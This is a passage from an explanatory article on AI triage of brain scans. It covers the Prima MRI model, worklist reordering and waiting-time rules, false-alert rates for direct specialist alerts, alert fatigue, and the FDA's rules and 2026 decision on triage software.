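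A difference of three and a half minutes is unlikely to matter to many patients. The difference is also between two groups of scans in the reordered queue, so part of it comes from the other scans waiting longer. The review *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* calls it a reduction "from 16 min to 12 min", which sounds like a comparison of waits before and after the queue was reordered.

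*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage et al., 2024) found no benefit from the software it tested, which flagged suspected hemorrhages in a floating pop-up. Radiologists at the University of Alabama at Birmingham read 3,716 head CTs without AI in May and June 2021, then 6,238 with it between September and December. Reports on scans with a hemorrhage took 147.1 minutes on average without AI and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The radiologists were right about 99.5% of scans without AI, which left little room for improvement. Their false positive rate rose slightly with it, from 0.2% to 0.7%.

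The study tested only a pop-up, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the software had reordered the list, though Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* presents the result as a failure of AI triage. In another hospital's results, covered by AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*, flagging scans slightly sped up phone calls to doctors but not reports. Doctors heard about hemorrhages after 63 minutes instead of 70, while report turnaround went from 60 minutes before AI to 63 minutes after.

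At least one study of flags found improvements. *Machine Learning and Improved Quality Metrics in Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2020), by Davis and colleagues, examined software that marks unread head CTs as likely to show a hemorrhage. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, report turnaround fell from 67 to 59 minutes and length of stay from 471 to 425 minutes. Reports arriving 8 minutes earlier can't fully explain stays that were 46 minutes shorter, so something else probably changed between the two periods.

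*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that after one hospital adopted AI triage, the average stay of patients with a brain hemorrhage fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days. Getting a report an hour or two sooner could prevent some complications, but an average drop of more than a day seems too large to come from triage alone.

#### Outpatients gain most

*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021) reports results for 8,723 head CTs, grouped by whether they were outpatient, inpatient or emergency scans. Radiologists opened flagged outpatient scans an average of 604 minutes sooner than unflagged ones, and flagged inpatient scans 38 minutes sooner. The difference was not significant for emergency scans, which radiologists already opened quickly.

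In the Geisinger test, which had the most dramatic result, the software examined 347 routine head CTs over three months and upgraded 94 to stat. Of the upgraded scans, 64% showed a hemorrhage. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for upgraded scans and 512 minutes for the others. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) describes this as a reduction from 512 to 19 minutes, but Arbabshirani and colleagues compared two groups of scans from the same three months, not the same kind of scan before and after the software was introduced.

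Comparing flagged with unflagged scans tends to exaggerate the benefit of flagging. Some patients with hemorrhages would have had quick reports anyway, because a technologist noticed the blood or a worried doctor called. Moving flagged scans ahead also makes the unflagged ones wait longer. But these effects can hardly explain all of the difference between 19 minutes for flagged scans and 512 for unflagged ones. Moving a scan from a list that radiologists read when they have time to one they read at once must shorten its wait considerably.

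Fast AI software doesn't get urgent scans read sooner unless it changes the reading order. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), AI finished reading emergency head CTs about 59 minutes before the radiologists did. Acting on the AI result immediately could save a patient at most that much time, but the study didn't test whether anyone would do so.

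On balance, a hospital using Prima to shorten waits should let it move outpatient scans up the list, not just mark them as urgent. The time saved is hard to predict from CT studies because brain MRIs take longer to read than head CTs and more often need a specialist. A scan at the top of the list might still have to wait until a specialist comes on duty.

### Patients whom the score leaves behind

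In the worked example, urgent patients whom the software missed waited only 19 minutes longer than before. Delays in practice can be much longer. In the London simulation, scans that the model rated normal, including any with a tumor it had missed, stayed in the queue until radiologists had read the abnormal ones, and some waited for months.

In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated the worklist of a German university hospital. AI triage cut the average turnaround for critical findings from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50, but they called the delays for cases the AI missed, which can't be seen from the average alone, extreme and dangerous.

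Patients can also wait longer because the software doesn't check for their disease. Mastrianni and colleagues modeled a queue of brain CTs from patients with three urgent conditions: a blocked large artery, a subdural hemorrhage and a subarachnoid hemorrhage. One AI device checked for blocked arteries and another for subdural hemorrhages. They gave the devices the average accuracy of FDA-cleared products, with sensitivities of 92% and 94%. Patients with those two conditions waited less. Patients with a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which neither device checked for, waited significantly longer than without AI, even though the model ranked their condition as more urgent than a subdural hemorrhage.

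Prima covers far more diseases than either device, so fewer patients should end up in this position. But patients with an early venous sinus thrombosis, which isn't among the 52 diagnoses, still might, and they would then wait longer each time Prima moved a scan with a stroke or hematoma ahead of theirs.

False alarms sometimes help patients whose disease a device isn't designed to detect. When Mastrianni and colleagues made the subdural device less selective, it began to flag subarachnoid hemorrhages by mistake, so those patients' scans were read sooner instead of being delayed. Prima might also flag diseases outside its list if they look similar to diseases on the list, which is another reason to choose a cutoff that flags more scans.

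A low score may also discourage a doctor from calling about a worrying patient, because the software seems to have cleared the scan. The study covered by AuntMinnie found that the software it tested detected only 69% of subdural hemorrhages, and warned of a "false sense of security". It would therefore be safer not to show doctors low scores at all.

#### Letting priority rise with time

The usual remedy is to raise a scan's priority the longer it waits. *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring* examines a simple rule for patients awaiting surgery at an Australian hospital:

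P = α × t

P is the patient's priority, α is a measure of urgency and t is the number of days on the list. Everyone's priority rises as they wait, so nobody stays at the bottom forever, but it rises faster for urgent patients.

Multiplying urgency by waiting time works for surgery, where patients wait for weeks, but it would be a poor rule for brain scans because every new scan starts with a score of zero, however urgent it is. Suppose a scan with an urgency of 0.1 has been waiting for 24 hours when one with an urgency of 0.9 arrives. The new scan takes three hours to catch up, when both scores are 2.7 (0.9 × 3 and 0.1 × 27). A patient with a fresh hematoma shouldn't have to wait three hours behind a scan that is probably normal.

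Adding the waiting time to the score avoids this problem:

priority = score + hours waited / 48

The new scan now starts at 0.9, and the old one has reached only 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If the old scan is still unread after about 38 hours, it ties with a newly arrived scan that scores 0.9. A hospital could change how long a low-scoring scan may wait by replacing 48 with another number.

An even simpler rule is to move any scan into the priority group once it has waited a fixed time, such as 24 hours. Staff can easily understand and check this rule, but it fails if the department is so far behind that most scans reach the limit. Most of the list then has priority, and radiologists are back to reading in order of arrival.

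Neither rule gets a missed emergency read quickly. A patient whose abscess gets a low score may still wait a day or more. But the rules prevent the wait of several weeks that made the spread of waiting times so wide in the London simulation, and they make other patients wait only slightly longer.

Patients seem willing to accept the exchange. Wood and colleagues asked 30 patients, family members and members of charities whether people with abnormal scans should jump the queue while people without abnormalities waited longer, and 29 strongly agreed. All 12 of the radiology staff they asked also strongly agreed. Fewer might have agreed if the question had mentioned that people whose abnormalities the software missed would wait longer too.

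### Would it help rural and weekend patients?

At Michigan, rural patients and people scanned on weekends are more likely to wait a long time for their reports. Prima's score doesn't depend on a patient's address or the day of the scan, so reading scans in order of priority would help those patients whose scans Prima identified as urgent. It might save more time for rural patients with urgent findings than for urban ones, because rural patients tend to wait longer now.

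Rural patients as a group could still wait longer. In the worked example, urgent patients wait 29 minutes on average and non-urgent patients wait 147. If 15% of urban patients' scans were urgent, their average wait would fall from 135 minutes to 129. If only 5% of rural patients' scans were urgent, because more of them were outpatients who had traveled for a planned scan, their average wait would rise to 141. A hospital that judged fairness by average turnaround would see the gap between the two groups widen, even though every urgent patient had the same chance of moving up.

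That result wouldn't necessarily be unfair, since the extra minutes fall on people who can safely wait. But it means triage is the wrong tool for closing the rural gap. The solution depends on why the gap exists. If rural scans wait because a small local hospital has its own list and few radiologists, ranking that list by urgency leaves the average wait there the same. Sending the scans to a list shared by radiologists across the health system would shorten it. The hospital could then use a priority score to decide which scans to send first.

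Moving a scan to the top of the list makes no difference while nobody is reading the list. Suppose a patient has an outpatient MRI at 10 am on Saturday and nobody reads routine scans until 8 am on Monday. The patient waits at least 46 hours, whatever the scan's priority score. On Monday morning, the score would save the patient only the hours it takes to work through the weekend's backlog.

The score could be much more useful if the radiologist on duty for emergencies also read the flagged outpatient scans. If there were 40 outpatient scans over a weekend, two of them urgent, the software would flag about four at the error rates from the worked example. Reading those four would take about an hour, and on most weekends neither urgent patient would have to wait until Monday. Without a score, the radiologist would have to read all 40 scans to find the two urgent ones, which would take about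 ten hours.

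## Alerting neurologists and neurosurgeons

A high priority score moves a scan up the worklist, but a radiologist still reads the scan before anyone acts. An alert could instead go straight to a neurologist or neurosurgeon, possibly before any radiologist has opened the scan. Todd Hollon, the neurosurgeon who led the Prima study, says the model can already do this. Citing him, Fromson wrote that for emergencies such as hemorrhages and strokes, Prima "can automatically alert providers so rapid action can be taken". The model would also recommend whom to alert, such as a stroke neurologist, as soon as the patient leaves the scanner.

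Lyu and colleagues describe a model that predicts referrals. They sent no alerts in the study and do not describe a system for sending them. Murphy went further than Hollon, writing in *AI accurately reads brain MRIs in seconds* that Prima "was configured to automatically alert the appropriate specialist".

A direct alert may save little time if the hospital already reorders its worklist. In the busy queue of the previous section, a flagged scan waits about 15 minutes and takes another 15 to read, so a radiologist could phone a specialist half an hour after the scan. A direct alert would save at most that half hour. It could save many hours when no radiologist is on duty, or when the delay comes after the report. For example, an outpatient's report goes to the family doctor, who has to notice it, decide on a referral and find a specialist with a free appointment.

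### How Prima picks a specialist

The referral head is a three-layer network that receives the same 10,240 numbers as the acuity head. It has a separate output for each subspecialty, so it can recommend several specialists for one patient, or none. The subspecialties are:

- **Neurology:** general, pediatrics, epilepsy, neurocritical care, neuroimmunology, cognitive, oncology, traumatic brain injury and stroke.
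- **Neurosurgery:** general, pediatrics, skull base, trauma, tumor and vascular.

The labels come from the same table of diagnoses as the acuity levels. A scan counts as needing the specialist listed for its diagnosis, whether or not the patient ever saw that specialist. Hospital records show which specialists patients saw, but Lyu and colleagues don't report comparing the labels with those records.

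The average AUROC was 85.1 ± 6.0% across neurosurgical subspecialties and 89.1 ± 5.0% across neurology subspecialties. For a typical neurology subspecialty, a scan that needed the referral scored higher than one that didn't about 89% of the time. The researchers chart the results for each subspecialty but give numbers only for the averages. If the ±6.0 is the standard deviation between subspecialties, at least one neurosurgical subspecialty probably had an AUROC below 80%.

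Both averages are lower than the 90.1% for diagnosis from images alone, although the labels come from the same diagnoses. One reason may be that a single subspecialty covers abnormalities that look very different. Vascular neurosurgeons, for example, treat both aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and cavernomas (clusters of abnormal small vessels).

The referral outputs also need careful interpretation, because Lyu and colleagues gave extra weight to rare referrals in training, as they did to rare diagnoses. Suppose 2% of scans need a stroke neurologist. Each of those scans then counts 49 times as much as a scan that doesn't, and for a scan whose true chance of needing the referral is p, the ideal output is:

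output = 49p / (49p + 1 − p)

A scan with a 10% chance of needing a stroke neurologist gets an output of 0.84, and one with the average chance of 2% gets 0.5. Software that sent an alert for every output above 0.5 would therefore send one for every scan with an above-average chance.

If the table lists only diagnoses, it can't account for the patient's age, although both specialties have a pediatric option. A Chiari malformation can need treatment at age 6 or 60. Prima can estimate a patient's age from the scan with an average error of 5.6 years, but a hospital would do better to look up the date of birth.

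### Three patients

Lyu and colleagues don't explain how a hospital should combine urgency with referral. The natural rule is to let the acuity level decide how fast a message goes out and the referral head decide who gets it. For three patients, it might work as follows:

| Finding | Likely acuity | Likely referral | Suitable message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-vessel stroke | High | Stroke neurology | Page at once |
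| First presentation of multiple sclerosis | Medium | Neuroimmunology | Referral within days |
| Pituitary adenoma | Medium | Skull base neurosurgery | Routine referral after the report |

The paper confirms only the referral for multiple sclerosis. The other entries are guesses.

In a large-vessel stroke, a clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries. Doctors can often remove the clot, but the benefit shrinks with each hour of delay, so an alert is worth some false alarms. An alert would help most if nobody suspected the stroke before the MRI, for instance because the patient was still sedated after an operation.

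A patient with newly discovered multiple sclerosis should see a neuroimmunologist soon, because early treatment can prevent relapses, but it makes little difference whether the specialist hears tonight or tomorrow. The doctor who ordered the scan should hear first, because they know the symptoms and can explain the result to the patient. Follow-up scans are a bigger problem, because many people with multiple sclerosis have regular MRIs and the label doesn't distinguish new disease from known disease. Without a check of the patient's record, Prima could keep recommending a referral to the clinic that ordered the scan.

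A pituitary adenoma is a usually benign tumor of the pituitary, a hormone gland beneath the brain. Many patients need only hormone tests and a later scan, and the doctor they need most is often an endocrinologist, but Prima can't recommend one. Sudden bleeding into the tumor is dangerous, though, because it can threaten sight and cut off vital hormones. The study's list has a single label for all pituitary adenomas, so only another label, such as intracranial hemorrhage, could mark a scan showing such bleeding as an emergency.

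The simple rule fails when a patient has two problems. If someone with a long-known adenoma falls and develops a subdural hematoma, the acuity is high and the referral head may recommend both a trauma surgeon and a skull base surgeon. Neither head identifies which finding is urgent, so the software would also page the skull base surgeon about a tumor that can wait. A hospital could avoid this by using the diagnosis head to trigger alerts for specific diagnoses, such as paging the stroke neurologist for a large-vessel stroke.

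### Most alerts could be false

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans are urgent and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. (Specificity is the share of non-urgent scans that the software correctly leaves alone.) The alerts are then:

- true alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false alerts: 980 × 0.1 = 98

Only 18 of the 116 alerts are correct, about one in six, and the software still misses two urgent patients. Most alerts are false because non-urgent scans outnumber urgent ones 49 to 1. Michigan averaged about 81 scans a day in the test year, so these rates would produce about nine alerts a day, eight of them false.

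The share of correct alerts depends much more on the specificity and on how common urgent scans are than on the sensitivity:

| Urgent scans per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 99% | 90% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 20 | 90% | 99% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
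| 5 | 90% | 90% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |

The last row is a problem for outpatients. They have the most to gain from a reordered worklist, but few of their scans are urgent, so alerts about these patients would be the least reliable.

In the one-week test of NeuroVFM, about nine in ten flagged studies were urgent, partly because urgent studies were common (155 of 1,155). If only 20 of every 1,000 studies were urgent and the error rates stayed the same, 58% of the alerts would be correct. Without the clinicians who dismissed most of the false alarms, that figure would be about 25%.

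#### Why the AUROC can't settle the matter

An AUROC alone isn't enough to calculate the number of false alerts. An alert system has to use a particular cutoff, while the AUROC summarizes performance over every possible cutoff, including ones no hospital would use to page a surgeon. The number of false alerts also depends on how common urgent scans are, which doesn't affect the AUROC.

As an example, take a subspecialty that 20 of every 1,000 patients need and an AUROC of 89.1%, Prima's neurology average. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a hospital could choose among these results:

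| False positive rate | True alerts | Missed patients | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36% |
| 5% | 11 | 9 | 49 | 18% |
| 10% | 14 | 6 | 98 | 12% |
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 196 | 8% |

None of these is attractive. Reaching both 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would require an AUROC of about 96.5%. Prima may do better on the most obvious emergencies, but its average results for referrals give no reason to expect it to perform as well as in the first example.

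Lyu and colleagues consider it worse to miss a diagnosis than to predict one in a normal patient. This is sensible for a worklist, where a false alarm delays other patients by a few minutes, but less convincing for alerts that interrupt an operation or wake someone at 3 am. A hospital should therefore use a stricter cutoff for alerts than for reordering the worklist, even though some urgent patients will then move up the worklist without triggering an alert.

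### Alert fatigue

People who get many false warnings start to ignore the true ones. This problem is called alert fatigue, and in hospitals it is known mainly from prescribing software, where doctors override most automatic drug warnings.

There is much less evidence from imaging. The hemorrhage trials in which pop-ups did not speed up reports are weak evidence about neurologists and neurosurgeons, because the pop-ups went to people already reading scans at a screen. A specialist who gets an alert may have to leave a patient, log in and find the right images among 25 sequences.

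If that takes five minutes, the 98 false alerts in the first example take up about eight hours of specialists' time per 1,000 scans. At Michigan's volume, that is about 40 minutes a day, split among several people. Many hospitals would accept this to find a stroke sooner. The bigger problem is probably that a specialist who has opened five normal scans in a row will wait until after clinic to open the sixth.

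A short, accurate description of the finding would help the specialist decide how soon to look at the scan. In *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, blinded experts found errors in about 10% of NeuroVFM's key findings and about 20% of GPT-5's. NeuroVFM also mixed up left and right much less often, which matters to a surgeon planning where to open the skull.

The best protection against alert fatigue is to have the radiologist on duty check flagged scans first. In the NeuroVFM test, clinicians dismissed 40 of 53 false alarms after reading only the text. If a radiologist removed the same share in the first example, 24 false alerts would remain alongside the 18 true ones. A radiologist who also looked at the images should remove more of the false alerts. The check would usually make the patient wait a few minutes longer. Direct alerts make the most sense when no radiologist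 is available.

### FDA rules for triage software

The United States already has a legal category for software that alerts specialists. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) created it in response to a request from the company Viz.ai, which the FDA had granted in February 2018. Viz.ai's product, ContaCT, searches CT scans for blocked brain arteries and notifies a stroke specialist.

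Software in this category analyzes images and notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review. The category has strict limits:

- The software must not mark a location on the image or direct the user's attention to one.
- It must not remove scans from the reading queue.
- It runs alongside normal care, which "remains the default option for all cases".

Clinicians are not supposed to use the alerts for diagnosis. The FDA lists such misuse among the risks, along with missed cases and delays for patients whose scans move down the list.

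Prima as described in the paper does more than this category allows. It predicts 52 diagnoses, and Lyu and colleagues present highlighted image regions as a way to explain its predictions. A company could probably offer a triage-only version without the highlighting or the full list of diagnoses. That version could fall into class II, which covers moderate-risk devices, and go through a 510(k) review, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

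The published results would not be enough for clearance. The manufacturer has to show that the software provides effective triage, for example by getting flagged scans reviewed sooner. It also has to test the software on enough patients for each important subgroup and type of scanner. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail. Lyu and colleagues did not measure how soon anyone reviewed a scan, and their urgency and referral results all come from one health system.

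#### The 2026 decision on exemptions

On April 1, 2026, the FDA denied an October 2025 petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the company Harrison.ai filed the petition and that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed it. The RSNA, a large radiology society, called the proposed exemption inadequate and potentially harmful.

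The petition's premise was that a company with one cleared product could judge the next one itself. The FDA replied that experience with one task may not carry over to another. Over several years, it had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared for one type of device, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or the results. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a device got worse. A doctor often doesn't know the true diagnosis when the software gives its answer, so an error may harm the patient before anyone recognizes it.

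Even a favorable decision would have been of little help to a first product based on Prima. Only manufacturers that already had a cleared triage device could have skipped review for a new one, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026).

The FDA has pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans, in which the agency agrees in advance to specified updates. Without such a plan, the manufacturer of a product based on Prima might need a new review just to edit the table of diagnoses and retrain a prediction head.

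### Who acts on an unread scan?

Suppose an outpatient has an MRI at 6 pm on a Friday, and Prima detects a subdural hematoma. The family doctor's office is closed, and nobody will read routine scans until Monday. The on-call neurosurgeon gets an alert, but she has never met the patient, who is already driving home.

Normally, the radiologist calls the ordering doctor about a dangerous finding, and the ordering doctor arranges treatment. An alert sent directly to a neurologist or neurosurgeon bypasses both. The FDA's rule keeps normal care in place, so a radiologist must still read the scan, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for acting before then. The surgeon may assume the radiologist will confirm the finding, while the radiologist may assume the surgeon has already called the patient.

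A hospital should decide who responds to alerts before it switches them on. One named person on each shift should be required to open flagged scans, and an unanswered alert should go to someone else after, say, ten minutes. Whoever responds needs the patient's phone number and the authority to send the patient to an emergency department. The ordering doctor should get a copy of the alert, but someone else has to be responsible at night.

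A dismissed alert is harder to handle. A neurologist might open a flagged scan on her phone, see nothing alarming and dismiss the alert. If a radiologist later finds a small stroke on a sequence she didn't open, it is unclear whether she was wrong to dismiss the alert or had only glanced at the scan as a courtesy. The safest rule is that dismissing an alert never lowers a scan's place in the worklist.

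The American College of Radiology wants the main users of such software to be physicians who can interpret the images without it, such as radiologists and others in imaging specialties. It isn't obvious that all neurosurgeons would qualify, even though they look at brain MRIs every day, let alone every neurologist on call. The college's members also feared that an exemption would shift the work of checking the software to hospitals, which get no dedicated payment for it. Small hospitals would mostly have to trust the manufacturer, though large ones might manage the checks themselves.

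Murphy reports that Hollon sees particular promise for Prima in rural areas where a neurology specialist may not be immediately available. But a small hospital without a stroke neurologist would need an agreement with a larger one about who answers Prima's alerts, who can open the images remotely and who arranges the transfer.

### Prima's clinical status

Prima is a research model. Lyu and colleagues promise to release its parameters "for investigational use only" under the MIT license. This standard open-source software license allows almost any use, including commercial use, but it doesn't replace FDA clearance for a medical product.

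Lyu and colleagues write that their study addresses only the first stage of a proposed certification pathway for medical AI, which resembles a doctor's training. In this stage, a model has to pass standardized tests and work through clinical scenarios, as a student does, before it moves on to supervised practice. Fromson also describes the research as in its initial stage of evaluation, in the same press release as the statement that Prima can alert providers.

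As of early December 2026, Prima doesn't appear to have FDA clearance or to be in routine use at any hospital. NeuroVFM isn't an approved device either. In July, AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) reported that NeuroVFM's developers still called it a research tool and that it needed broader testing in other health systems.
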